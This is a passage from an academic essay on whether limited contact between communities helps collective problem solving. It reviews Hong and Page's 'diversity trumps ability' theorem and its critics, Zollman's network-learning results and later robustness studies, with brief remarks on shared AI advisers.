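A community can also maintain a variety of solutions when all its members follow the same rule, provided they don't all copy the current best one. In *Better than Best*, Wu (2023) simulated communities of a hundred agents on rugged landscapes with over a million possible solutions. In most rounds, each agent tries one small change to her own solution and keeps it if it helps. Every few rounds, she also looks at her contacts' solutions. In one kind of community, she copies the best of these. In the other, she copies a randomly chosen contact whose solution is better than hers.

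An agent whose solution scores 30 might have contacts whose solutions score 50 and 60. Small changes can raise the 60 only to a local optimum of 65, but they can raise the 50 to 90. If all agents in this position copy their best contact, they all adopt the solution that scores 60, and nobody discovers the one that scores 90. If they instead copy any contact whose solution is better than their own, some adopt the one that scores 50 and may improve it to 90.

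The community that copied anything better was slower than the one that copied the best, but it finished higher in more than 74 per cent of the settings Wu tried, including all of those where agents copied less often than every round. With more contacts, the community that copied the best did considerably worse, while the other still did well. Changing what members copied therefore preserved transient diversity even in a closely connected group. Wu suggests this as a more practical policy than restricting contact.

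The policy has an incentive problem. In mixed communities, agents who copied the best scored higher early on and then benefited from what the more adventurous agents discovered. Since everyone reached the same solution in the end, an individual would do better to let others explore. Wu's suggested remedies include funding for exploratory work, credit for working where few others do, and scientists who try odd ideas for fun.

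Wu's agents can tell exactly how good a solution is, but the simulated scientists in *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, April 2026) cannot. Each scientist runs experiments and fits a small neural network to the results, and this network serves as her theory. The scientists share data and copy parts of one another's theories. They can judge a theory only by how well it fits the data they have collected, while Louis and Dubova can also check how well it describes the whole simulated world.

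Across 2,301 simulations, the scientists overestimated their theories whatever their copying habits, and they overestimated them more when they preferred to copy theories that looked successful. Communities with this preference discarded bad theories efficiently, but they tried a narrower range and missed better ones. When scientists adjusted their copying to make their theories look as successful as possible, the theories got worse. A theory can look good because its owner has mostly run experiments where it works, and colleagues who copy it because of those experiments also copy the flaws they missed.

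This is a problem for any scheme that rewards success, including Kitcher's. In his model, egoists compete for a prize that goes only to a correct answer. If a community instead rewards answers that merely look correct, ambitious people may be drawn to the same mistake.

### Spreading effort without separating people

Kitcher's argument supports spreading effort over several methods, but it relies on researchers seeing how many others are using each method before they choose one. Suppose the six researchers instead live in two communities of three, and neither community knows that the other exists. When all three members of a community use the first method, each has a 0.204 chance of the prize. A member who switched methods would have a 0.150 chance, so nobody switches. All six end up using the first method, and the chance that anyone solves the problem falls from 0.83 back to 0.69.

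Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, found the same effect in a larger simulation. Five hundred scientists, rewarded under Strevens's Marge scheme, chose between an easier and a harder project. The projects offered equal rewards and, once enough people had joined, equal chances of success. Each scientist could see what others were working on only within a certain distance. With a range of 24 units, the minimum needed to see everybody, the group divided itself well. At 12 units or less, most scientists chose the easier project, although the group needed most of them on the harder one. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder project. Scientists who saw few colleagues overestimated how much the easier project needed them.

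Muldoon and Weisberg present this as an objection to Kitcher and Strevens, because real scientists mostly know only what their friends and close colleagues are doing. Scientists also can't easily estimate the rest from what they see, since they tend to know people who do similar work and have little idea how many others there are. If Muldoon and Weisberg are right, credit divides effort less well in actual science than in the models, and better information about who is working on what would help.

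Knowing what others are trying is different from knowing their results. A community could announce what it is trying without reporting how the trial is going. Limiting contact is another way to spread effort, but it needs a separate argument, because researchers in Kitcher's model learn nothing from results until somebody has solved the problem.

Separation would help the six researchers if it led the two communities to estimate the odds differently. If one community thought the second method was more likely to succeed, all three of its members would work on it, and the overall chance of success would be 0.875, higher than with the prize in a single connected group. But nothing in Kitcher's model would make separate communities disagree. To disagree, they would need different evidence or different ways of judging it, and two communities that took their odds from the same adviser would probably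 have neither.

Credit is also harder to arrange for towns and churches than for chemists. A town that tries an unlikely way of running its schools wins no prize if the idea works, and its neighbours can copy it freely. Somebody could pay towns to take such risks, as research funders do for scientists, but they would still have to decide which towns had succeeded. Kitcher's assumption that everyone recognizes a correct answer is much less plausible for schools than for the structure of a molecule.

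## The Hong–Page theorem on diverse problem solvers

Kitcher's researchers all reason alike, and they try different methods only because the prize gives them a reason to. The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page studied groups whose members already search for solutions in different ways. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagine an organization that tests a thousand applicants for work on a hard problem and finds that all of them do reasonably well. It can hire the twenty with the highest scores or twenty chosen at random. Hong and Page describe conditions under which the random twenty do better, and sum up the result as "diversity trumps ability".

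Hong and Page's explanation is that top scorers tend to resemble one another. If they all search the same way, they get stuck at the same solutions, so twenty of them are little better than one. A weaker solver who searches differently may improve on the solution where they are stuck.

Hong and Page use "diversity" to mean differences in how people represent a problem and look for solutions. They think race, sex, age and training may influence both, but they warn that groups whose members have different identities often have more conflict and more trouble communicating. Their model includes none of these factors.

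### A ring of eight points

A small example shows how the mechanism works. Eight possible solutions stand in a ring, so that point 1 follows point 8.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 20 | 50 | 30 | 80 | 10 | 5 | 100 | 40 |

Each solver has an ordered list of two different step sizes from 1, 2 and 3, which she uses in turn. She looks that many points ahead and moves there if the value is higher. She stops when neither step leads to a higher value. The order of the steps matters, so there are six possible solvers.

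Solver (1, 2) starts at point 1, looks one point ahead and moves to point 2, worth 50. Then she looks two points ahead and moves to point 4, worth 80. Points 5 and 6 are both worse, so she stops at point 4, a local optimum. Solver (1, 3) takes over from there. She also rejects point 5, but three points ahead she finds point 7, worth 100.

Averaged over all eight starting points, solver (1, 2) scores 87.5 alone, the best of the six, and (2, 1) comes second with 85. Together they do no better than (1, 2) alone, because they have the same step sizes and both get stuck at point 4. Solver (2, 3) averages 82.5, and (1, 3) is joint last with 72.5. Yet (2, 3) and (1, 3) together reach 100 from every starting point, because point 7 is the only one that stops them both. Twelve of the fifteen possible pairs always reach 100, and the other three are those whose members have the same step sizes in a different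 order.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem assumes a finite set X of solutions and a function V that gives each solution a value between 0 and 1. One solution, x*, has the value 1. Each solver has a function φ from X to X, and a solver who starts at x stops at φ(x). Her ability is the average of V(φ(x)) over all starting points, with the same weights for every solver.

A random group consists of N₁ such solvers drawn from a pool with replacement, so the same solver can be drawn more than once. A group of the best consists of the N₁ solvers with the highest ability among a larger number N drawn in the same way. According to the theorem, with probability one there are sizes N₁ and N for which the random group outperforms the group of the best.

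This holds only under a long list of assumptions. Hong and Page state some of them outright and build others into the set-up. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, a critique revised in 2025, counts eleven, which come down to these:

| Assumption | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| All solvers value every solution in the same way | Disagreement about what counts as success |
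| One solution is best, and any solver who reaches it stays there | Failure to recognize the right answer |
| No two solutions have the same value | Sideways moves that improve nothing |
| No solver ever makes a solution worse | Mistakes that the group accepts |
| A solver who starts again where she stopped gets no further | Learning and second thoughts |
| *Difficulty*: every solver fails from at least one starting point | An expert who is always right |
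| *Diversity*: at every solution except the best, some solver in the pool can move on | Problems on which everybody gets stuck in the same place |
| *Uniqueness*: one solver has more ability than any other | Two different solvers who tie for first place and help each other |
| A group stops only where all its members are stuck | Deadlock, misunderstanding and lack of time |
| The pool supplies unlimited identical copies of each solver, and groups can be as large as necessary | Hiring from a limited number of people who all differ |

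The eight-point ring meets all these conditions, so it can illustrate the proof. Suppose a group of ten is formed by rolling a die ten times, with each roll picking one of the six solvers and repeats allowed. This group fails to find point 7 only if all ten have the same two step sizes, which happens about once in twenty thousand tries. More generally, if the rarest solver comes up with probability m on each draw, the chance that n random solvers are all stuck at a particular wrong solution is at most (1 − m)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

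If we next roll the die two hundred times and keep the best ten solvers, those ten will almost certainly all be copies of (1, 2), since about thirty-three of the rolls will produce her. Ten copies get stuck exactly where one does, and they average 87.5, while the random ten score 100. Hong and Page note that the best solvers are identical only in this simplified version of the theorem. In a more general version, they are similar.

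### The simulation

Hong and Page also ran a larger version of the ring on a computer, with 2,000 points that each had a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three different step sizes between 1 and 12, which gives 1,320 possible solvers. The program ranked the solvers by average score, then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten chosen at random. In each team, the first solver searched until it got stuck, the second continued from there, and so on, repeating the cycle until no solver could find an improvement.

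In one typical run, the best solver averaged 87.3 on her own and the worst 84.3. The team of the ten best scored 93.2 and the random team 94.7. Averages over fifty runs show the same pattern:

| Team size and largest step | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 solvers, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 solvers, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 solvers, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

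The gap is narrower for teams of twenty because the twenty best solvers are more varied than the ten best. It is wider when steps can go up to 20, because a random team is then drawn from 6,840 possible solvers and so is more varied.

*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) confirmed the effect within the model by repeating the simulation with teams of nine on a thousand random rings. The random team won 97.6 per cent of the time, but its advantage was only about two points. Differences in ability were also small compared with the gains from teamwork. In Hong and Page's typical run, the best solver scored just three points more than the worst, while the random team scored nine points more than its average member did alone. We can't infer from these results what would happen where the most able people are far better than everyone else.

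### Is the theorem trivial?

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that neither the theorem nor the simulation supports the slogan. She first pointed out an error in the theorem's diversity assumption. Hong and Page required only that, for every wrong solution, some solver can move to a different one, not necessarily a better one. If two solutions have the same value, solvers can swap one for the other and never reach the best. Assuming that no two solutions have the same value fixes the error. Page replied in 2015 that a condition in his 2007 book already excluded such cases, but Romaniega points out that the condition as printed has the same gap.

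Thompson's more serious objection is that the corrected theorem is trivial. Its assumptions guarantee that all the solvers together will always find the best solution and that the best solver alone will not. Since extra copies of the best solver add nothing, the theorem in effect compares the whole pool with one of its members. It also requires identical copies of solvers, which an employer choosing among real applicants would not have. In Thompson's own example, which also uses a die, the theorem's claim is that fifty solvers drawn from a pool of six will outperform the best fifty of ten thousand drawn from the same six.

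Romaniega goes further and proves a version of the theorem in a few lines, without copies or probability. He also finds a mistake in Hong and Page's justification for the uniqueness assumption. They say that there will be a single best solver if no two solutions have the same value and all starting points are equally likely. Romaniega constructs a case in which two solvers tie for best and together always find the best solution, so no random group can do better. This doesn't refute the theorem, which assumes a single best solver, but it shows how much the result depends on the best solvers being copies of one solver.

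The political theorist Hélène Landemore has relied on the theorem more than anyone. In the conference draft *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, Landemore and Sakai (2024) respond to the charge of triviality by noting that every theorem's conclusion is already contained in its premises. They argue that this one is still worth knowing because most people expect the best individuals to make the best group. That is a fair answer to the charge, but it does not address the copies. The surprising claim was that twenty random applicants could beat the top twenty of a thousand different people. The theorem does not prove this, and only the simulation is relevant to it.

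The simulation is not an instance of the theorem either. Thompson notes that the second-highest point on the big ring will usually be too far from the highest for any solver to get from there to the top. Every solver who reaches the second-highest point is then stuck, which violates the theorem's diversity assumption. Grim and colleagues accept this and treat the simulation, rather than the theorem, as the main evidence.

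### Diversity or randomness

Thompson also objected to the simulation. She suspected that the random team won because it was random, not because it was diverse, since computer scientists have known for decades that a random choice can improve a search. To test this, she built teams with the greatest possible diversity by Hong and Page's own measure, and all of them did worse than the median of two hundred random teams. She added that because the measure records how much two lists disagree, one could just as well call it "hostility" and conclude that employers should hire people who can't stand one another.

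The problem is that the measure compares two lists position by position, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different even though they contain the same steps. In the eight-point ring, (1, 2) and (2, 1) would count as maximally diverse, though neither can help the other. Grim and colleagues instead built teams, without any randomness, whose members together covered as many step sizes as possible. These teams did significantly better than the random ones. Daniel Singer, one of the group, made the same defence at greater length in a 2019 paper. It is a good answer to Thompson because it identifies what helps a team, which is having more kinds of step to try when it is stuck.

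Daniel Kuehn had already argued in 2017 that Thompson's other criticisms do little harm to the way political theorists use the result. Grim and colleagues agree, as long as the claim is only that diversity *can* beat ability. They think many people who cite the result have claimed far more. One medical author, for example, used it to argue that medicine should move away from relying on evidence-based practice and adopt a plurality of models.

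### Problems on which ability wins

On Hong and Page's ring, the value of one point gives no information about the value of the next. Grim and colleagues argue that this makes the "best" solvers merely lucky. On one of their random rings, steps 4 and 12 appeared in the lists of all nine best solvers. On the next two rings, neither step appeared in any of the best solvers' lists. A solver who does well on one problem but has no better chance than anyone else on a similar one is hardly an expert.

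They therefore made the rings smoother by giving random values only to points some distance apart and joining these with straight slopes. On smoother rings, the same kinds of solver repeatedly did well. Nearly all the best ones had a step of 1, which lets a solver climb a slope to its top, and most had a step of 12, which gave the best chance of jumping across a valley. Once the random values were more than about four points apart on average, the team of the best solvers beat the random team by a small but consistent margin (0.760 against 0.756 in one case, out of a maximum of 1).

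With random values about eight points apart, the random team regained the lead when solvers could take steps of up to 24, because a wider choice of steps gives a varied team more to try. Larger teams also helped the random solvers, while smaller teams helped the best solvers. Teams that mixed the two kinds did better than either in many respects.

Grim and colleagues also found that the way solvers worked together mattered, although Hong and Page had reported that their findings did not seem to depend on it. In the relay, each solver starts where the last one stopped. In a tournament, all solvers search from the same point at once and then move together to the best place anyone has found. Random teams had a much greater advantage in tournaments than in relays.

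The Hong–Page result depends on how smooth the problem is, how many methods exist and how the group exchanges its findings, and nobody has measured these for a town deciding how to run its schools. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, by Samuli Reijula and Jaakko Kuorikoski, replicates two of Hong and Page's models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

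### Landemore's case for democracy

Landemore uses the theorem to argue that democracies make better decisions than experts would. She thinks nobody can foresee which problems a country will face, so nobody can choose the right experts in advance. The easiest way to get a suitable variety of thinkers, she argues, is to include everyone. She calls this "numbers trump ability". She believes an uninformed participant might slow the discussion but would not spoil the result, because deliberation filters out bad ideas.

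Romaniega replies that this filtering is one of the theorem's assumptions. If no solver ever makes a solution worse, an extra participant does no harm. But the theorem gives no reason to expect that real citizens never make solutions worse, and letting everybody in makes this less likely. Romaniega also proves a rival theorem in which group members can undo one another's progress and reach a deadlock, and a capable group with little diversity outperforms a fully diverse group that is only slightly less capable. Romaniega uses this theorem to show that other assumptions, at least as plausible, can reverse the slogan, and doesn't offer it as a description of politics.

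Landemore faces a more direct problem. Under the theorem's assumptions, a large enough random group always finds the best solution, and all its members agree that it is best. But Landemore herself says that deliberation rarely produces unanimity. If she is right, at least one of the assumptions is false of the democracies she wants to defend.

Her more recent position is less sweeping. Landemore and Sakai set out to review all the related models, starting from 2,662 publications that cite Hong and Page's paper or Page's book. They conclude that experts are more reliable where the probabilities are known, and that power should shift towards larger groups of non-experts as uncertainty grows. This fits the finding that the best solvers win on smooth landscapes, where skill carries over from one problem to the next. The case for including everyone then depends on how predictable a question is,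 and people may disagree about that too.

John Weymark, in *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015), shows that the theorem can't apply to a choice between two options. If one option is right and the other wrong, the diversity assumption requires that some solver can move from the wrong option, and she can only move to the right one. She therefore finds the right option wherever she starts, which the difficulty assumption forbids. So the theorem lends no support to a yes-or-no referendum. It might still be relevant to the earlier stage, when people are drafting the proposal and can change it in many ways.

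Jacob Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, thinks critics have dismissed the whole idea too quickly. He accepts that the theorem does not literally apply to realistic cases and that diversity doesn't trump ability. But he wants to keep the mechanism he calls baton-passing, in which one person takes a problem as far as she can and someone who approaches it differently takes it further. Barrett argues that this happens under much looser conditions than the theorem requires, can help explain gradual improvement over time, and works even in bargaining between people who don't share values.

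The eight-point ring supports him on the first point, since two solvers were enough and neither needed a copy. But baton-passing isn't guaranteed to help, because the next person must be able to improve on the current solution and the others must accept the improvement.

### Passing work between communities

Applying this to deliberating communities requires treating each one as a solver with its own way of searching. Suppose one community searches like solver (2, 3) and another like (1, 3), and both start at point 1 of the small ring. If they never communicate, the first gets stuck at a solution worth 30 and the second at one worth 50. If they compare results only at the end, both can adopt the solution worth 50. If either gives its solution to the other to work on, they reach 100.

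The gain requires both varied methods and contact, so Hong and Page's result does not support isolation. This also fills in part of Manor's reply to defenders of federalism. Places with different institutions may produce people who think differently, but the wider society benefits only when one place can continue another's unfinished work.

Solvers need not be in constant contact. In a tournament, they search separately for a while before they compare results, and this arrangement favoured varied teams most. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, compared relays, in which each person builds on a predecessor's solution, with groups whose members work alone and then keep the best result. Which arrangement did better depended on the solvers' skill and the complexity of the problem.

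The next community also has to understand the solution it receives. Hong and Page admit that people who represent a problem differently may have trouble understanding one another's solutions. They suggest that firms hire people who see problems in similar ways but search for answers differently, but communities can't choose one another that way. A monastery may have found an excellent way to care for its old members, but a town can make little use of the method if it depends on a vow of obedience.

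Hong and Page's solvers also never learn new ways of searching, so they stay equally diverse however often they meet. Real communities that trade solutions are likely to pick up one another's habits as well. If contact reduces the diversity that makes it useful, some distance might be worth keeping, but that argument requires a model in which contact changes people. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, simulated diversity of ability and diversity of knowledge. Mixing agents with different abilities worked best over any length of time. When agents differed in knowledge, however, keeping similar ones together worked best in the long run, because it preserved the differences across the population as a whole.

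For the same reason, sharing an AI adviser is not in itself a loss on Hong and Page's account. An adviser that told every community the best solution found so far would let each build on the others' work, and might do this better than the communities could themselves. The harm would come from an adviser that taught them all to search in the same way. Suppose it correctly worked out that (1, 2) is the best rule on the small ring, and all six solvers adopted it. The group, which used to reach 100 from every starting point, would now get stuck at 80 from five of the eight. Yet five of the six solvers would score higher on their own than before, and the sixth would score the same, so none of them would have reason to complain about the advice.

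## The Zollman effect and how far it holds

In Hong and Page's model, a solver learns the exact value of every point she looks at, so results never mislead her. But in medicine, a good treatment can do badly in its first few trials, and doctors who hear about those trials may give it up. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Kevin Zollman showed that a group facing this problem can do better when its members see fewer of one another's results. The Zollman effect is the only one of the four arguments for independence that directly supports limited contact.

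### Four doctors

Zollman begins with four doctors who can use an old treatment, which they understand well, or a new one that may be better or worse. Doctor A thinks the new treatment is better with probability 0.33, B with 0.49, C with 0.51 and D with 0.66. Each uses the treatment she thinks better, so A and B stay with the old one while C and D try the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but C and D both get slightly disappointing results. All four agree that such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

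They meet and report. D, the most hopeful of them, now has two bad results to take into account, and Bayes' rule gives her new probability as

(0.66 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.66 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.34 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.1056 / 0.2280 ≈ 0.46.

The top of the fraction is the probability that the treatment is better and both results are bad. The bottom adds the probability that it is worse and both results are bad. The same calculation takes A to 0.18, B to 0.30 and C to 0.32. Everyone is now below one half, so they all use the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new one from this, so they never go back to it. Even though the new treatment is better, the chance of two bad results is 16 per cent.

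If D had known only her own result, her probability would have fallen to 0.56, and she would have tried the new treatment again.

Zollman leaves the example there, but we can calculate what happens next. Suppose the better treatment gives a good result in 60 per cent of all trials. If all four doctors see every result, they permanently abandon it with probability 4/9, or about 44 per cent. D has the same chance of abandoning it if she works alone, since in both cases the last supporter gives up when bad results outnumber good ones by two. C, working alone, gives up when bad results outnumber good ones by one, which happens with probability 2/3. If C and D never see each other's results, both give up only 30 per cent of the time. Separation therefore raises the chance that someone keeps using the better treatment from 56 to 70 per cent. A and B benefit only once somebody tells them, so the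 separation has to end at some point.

The doctors' mistake is permanent because they get evidence about the new treatment only by using it. If another hospital kept publishing results on the treatment regardless of what these four doctors did, they would eventually see they were wrong.

### A royal family

Zollman took the general model from economics. Bala and Goyal (1998), in *Learning from Neighbours*, studied people who repeatedly choose between actions of unknown value and learn from their own results and those of their neighbours. In the simplest case, action A succeeds half the time. Action B succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, and nobody knows which. Each person chooses B if she thinks it is probably the better action. When she sees n trials of B with s successes, she multiplies her odds that B is better by

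((0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε))^(2s − n).

Trials of A leave her odds unchanged.

The people in this model never try an action just to learn about it, and they draw no conclusions from what their neighbours choose. A real doctor who saw a colleague suddenly return to the old treatment might guess that the colleague had heard bad news about the new one from somebody else. Bala and Goyal left out this kind of inference to keep the mathematics manageable.

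Bala and Goyal prove that in a connected society, where information can pass from anyone to anyone else through a chain of neighbours, everybody does equally well in the long run. If one action is better, either everyone ends up using it or nobody does. An example in their 1996 working paper, *Learning from Neighbors*, shows that which of these happens can depend on who sees whose results.

An infinite number of people stand in a line, and each sees her own results and those of the people on either side. Everyone also sees the results of five particular people, whom Bala and Goyal call the royal family. B succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and everyone starts out mildly in favour of it, with a probability between 0.5 and 0.69. In the first round everybody tries B, which produces an infinite amount of evidence. But there is about a 1 per cent chance that all five royals fail. Each person then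 sees at least five failures and at most three successes, which pushes her probability below one half. Everyone switches to A and never discovers the mistake. A famous hospital could have the same effect as the royals, and so perhaps could an AI system that everyone consults.

Without the royal family, the chance of this outcome is zero. Each person has some chance, λ, of never seeing a run of results bad enough to put her off B. People with no neighbours in common see independent results, so the probability that all m of them give up on B is at most (1 − λ)^m. If λ is only 0.1, this is about half a per cent for fifty people, and it approaches zero as the line grows. One person who sticks with B is enough to prevent the outcome, because her neighbours learn from her, their neighbours learn from them, and so on.

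### Rings, wheels and complete groups

The royal family adds links to the society and makes a few people far more visible than the rest, and either change might have caused the harm. Zollman tried to separate the two effects by simulating small groups of scientists. In a ring, which he calls a cycle, each scientist sees the results of the two beside her. In a wheel, one member of the ring is also linked to everyone else. In a complete group, each scientist sees everyone's results.

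Zollman made the new method better than the old one, gave each scientist a random starting belief, and simulated each group 10,000 times. A run ended in failure when everyone was using the old method, and in success when everyone was more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new one was better. Rings succeeded most often, then wheels, then complete groups. With ten scientists, a ring succeeded about 97 per cent of the time and a complete group about 89 per cent. Complete groups did worst even though they have no central scientist, so the hub alone could not explain why wheels did worse than rings.

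He then simulated every possible network of three to six members, again with 10,000 runs each. The density of a network is the share of possible links that exist. Six people can form fifteen pairs, and a ring links six of those pairs, so its density is 0.4. Among the groups of six, density predicted failure better than any other common measure. Only clustering, the extent to which a person's contacts are also linked to each other, noticeably improved the prediction. How unequally the links were distributed had no correlation with success. By contrast, Zollman explains in his survey of the field that unequal connections do harm when people simply average one another's opinions, because the group gives too much weight to the opinions of the best-connected people.

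Dense groups failed because they reacted too strongly to bad luck. Zollman compared the complete group of six with the most reliable group of six. After a disappointing round, about four times as many people changed methods in the complete group. When only one person was still using the new method, the complete group was almost three times as likely to abandon it in the next round.

Reliable groups were slow, however. Four of the five most reliable six-member networks would have split in two if they had lost any single link, while the five fastest were complete (every member linked to every other) or nearly so. Larger complete groups reached the truth sooner than small ones, but larger rings took longer. Zollman says the choice between speed and reliability depends on the circumstances.

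The simulations also cover only the case where the new method is better. When the old method is better, every group eventually settles on it, because anyone who keeps trying the new one will find out that it is worse. Limited contact only delays that discovery. Nobody knows beforehand which method is better, so the expected benefit of limited contact is smaller than in the simulations. If most new ways of living are worse than custom, as Mill thought, limited contact will usually delay learning and bring no benefit, though the rare success may last for centuries.

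Cutting people off completely is worse. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) simulated learning on networks of real-world contacts and on artificial ones, and found that random networks did badly when they broke into separate pieces. Some pieces contained nobody inclined to try the new option, and no news of it could reach them. If starting beliefs are random, an isolated group of three has a one in eight chance of starting this way.

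### Stomach ulcers and stubborn scientists

Zollman returned to the problem in 2010, using the history of research on peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper gut. Since 1875 some researchers had suspected that bacteria cause them, while others blamed acid. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of more than a thousand people that found no bacteria in the stomach. His staining method was poor at detecting the bacterium responsible, but the study was large and careful, and in the usual account it ended research on bacteria for decades. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with success, but he could not publish his results and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* was the main cause, and they won the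 Nobel Prize for it in 2005. Zollman suggested that the truth might have come out sooner if fewer people had read Palmer's study.

The case has become the standard illustration of the Zollman effect, but the usual account of it is probably wrong. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) used digital text analysis to examine English-language ulcer research from the decade before Palmer's study. They found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. Earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others had failed to reproduce their findings. Cutting the nerve that controls stomach acid seemed to work as a treatment. Many researchers were weighing acid alongside stress, heredity and other causes rather than choosing between two theories. Palmer even cited a paper that had warned about his staining method.

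Radomski and colleagues conclude that the case does not show harm from too much communication, and they doubt that other historical examples will be easy to find. Medical researchers did abandon bacterial theories too early, so this remains a case of premature convergence. But the failed replications pointed to real faults in the theories of the time, and it is hard to see how hearing less about those failures would have helped.

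Zollman's other result from 2010 does not depend on the history. He changed the model so that scientists are unsure about both methods and can hold their starting beliefs more or less firmly. The firmness of a belief works like an amount of imaginary past data. One scientist might start as though she had seen two successes and two failures. If she then runs a thousand trials and gets 480 successes, her estimate of the success rate falls from 0.5 to 0.48. Another might start as though she had seen 3,500 of each. The same trial results lower her estimate only to 0.4975.

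In groups of seven, rings still did best when scientists held their beliefs loosely. When their beliefs could rest on imaginary successes and failures, up to 7,000 of each, complete groups did best. Stubborn scientists keep testing a method whatever they hear, so sharing everything no longer ends the research too soon. But in a ring, each stubborn scientist receives too little evidence to change her mind. Many of these rings had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counted as failure. When the limit was about 3,000, it made almost no difference who saw whose results.

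Stubbornness and limited contact are therefore substitutes, and a community that has both may keep its disagreements indefinitely. This matters for any proposal to separate communities, because a sect that already holds its beliefs very firmly probably needs to hear more from outsiders.

### Where the effect disappears

In Zollman's simulations, each scientist ran a thousand trials per round, and the better method succeeded 50.1 per cent of the time against 50 per cent for the other. This small difference makes the problem very hard, since about 46 per cent of such batches make the better method look worse. Zollman reported that the size of the effect changed with the difference between the methods, but that rings outperformed wheels and wheels outperformed complete groups at every setting.

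Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tested this over a much wider range. They compared rings with complete groups of 4 to 100 agents, let the better method's success rate vary from 0.501 to 0.7, and gave each agent between 1 and 6,000 trials per round. They ran each setting at least 10,000 times. For groups of ten with a thousand trials per round, the effect soon vanished as the better method improved:

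| Success rate of the better method | Batches of 1,000 trials that make it look worse | Ring's advantage over a complete group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | about 8 percentage points |
| 0.51 | 25% | under 2 percentage points |
| 0.525 | 5% | none |

Larger batches also weakened the effect, because a large sample is less likely to mislead. Larger groups weakened it too, because they collect more data each round. With a hundred agents and a success rate of 0.501, complete groups reached the truth 99.12 per cent of the time and took 20 rounds on average. Rings reached it 100 per cent of the time but took 1,977 rounds on average.

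A rough calculation shows how many cures could be lost in gaining that last percentage point. Suppose the agents are 100 doctors who together treat 100,000 patients in each round, and the better treatment cures one more patient in every thousand. A group that settles on the worse treatment loses 100 cures per round. Less than 1 per cent of complete groups do this, so the average loss is about 0.9 cures per round. Now suppose that a tenth of the doctors in the ring are still using the worse treatment during its 1,957 extra rounds. The ring then loses ten cures per round, or nearly 20,000 in all, and would need some 22,000 further rounds to make up for them.

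The effect is thus largely confined to groups with few researchers, small samples and nearly equal options. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw complete groups do better than rings in this model, and they allow that the effect may persist elsewhere at a size too small to detect. They still think their results should lower confidence that it matters much in real communities, since nobody knows which settings those communities correspond to. They also note two laboratory experiments that found some evidence of a similar effect. People answer easy questions quickly and stay stuck on hard ones, so the questions a community is still arguing about will tend to be hard. The effect could therefore be more common in real communities than it is among all possible settings of the model.

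Which network does better also depends on how the scientists behave. Rosenstock and colleagues repeated simulations by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which each of eight scientists sometimes tries the option she thinks is worse. Rings did better when scientists did this 5 per cent of the time, but complete groups did better at 35 per cent, presumably because scientists who explore anyway don't need protection from discouraging results and can benefit from one another's discoveries. Both differences shrank as the better option became easier to recognize. Complete groups also do better in a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, where some agents care only about persuading the others.

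In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (2018), Frey and Šešelja rebuilt Zollman's 2010 model with different assumptions about what makes a theory successful, how scientists interact, and how they assess theories before choosing one. They found that whether and how much contact affects a community's efficiency depends heavily on the context. Zollman describes simulations by Borg and colleagues in which scientists exchange arguments rather than bare results. In these simulations, whether communication helps scientists depends partly on how willing they are to share arguments against their own position.

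*Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) finds that network density has an ambiguous effect even when people reason as Bayesians. People's choices respond more to their own information in a sparse network, but strong evidence can more easily overturn a mistaken consensus in a dense one. Which effect matters more depends on the kind of information people receive.

### Other ways to keep options open

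Rosenstock and colleagues point out that the case for limited contact oddly implies that people should share less data precisely when good data are scarce. They suggest that people could instead explore more, or demand more evidence before they drop a theory. To illustrate the second remedy, suppose the four doctors share everything but agree to keep using the new treatment until they have twenty results. They then lose the better treatment about 24 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent when they share without such a rule and 30 per cent when C and D work separately. The drawback is that some patients will get the new treatment for longer, even if it is worse.

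Many other mechanisms can preserve transient diversity in models, and some of them are unattractive. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor 2022) lists seven, including confirmation bias, distrust between groups, and prejudice that makes a dominant group ignore what others find. Any of these can keep people testing an unpopular option for longer. The people who do the extra testing are not always the ones who benefit. In one model, industry scientists read everyone else's research but keep their own secret. The academics have less evidence and so spend longer on inferior options, and the industry scientists learn from the academics' mistakes.

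All these mechanisms delay agreement, and in medicine the delay harms patients. If the mechanisms are too strong, the disagreement may become permanent. Companies can also exploit disagreement, as tobacco firms did when they paid for research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking caused lung disease.

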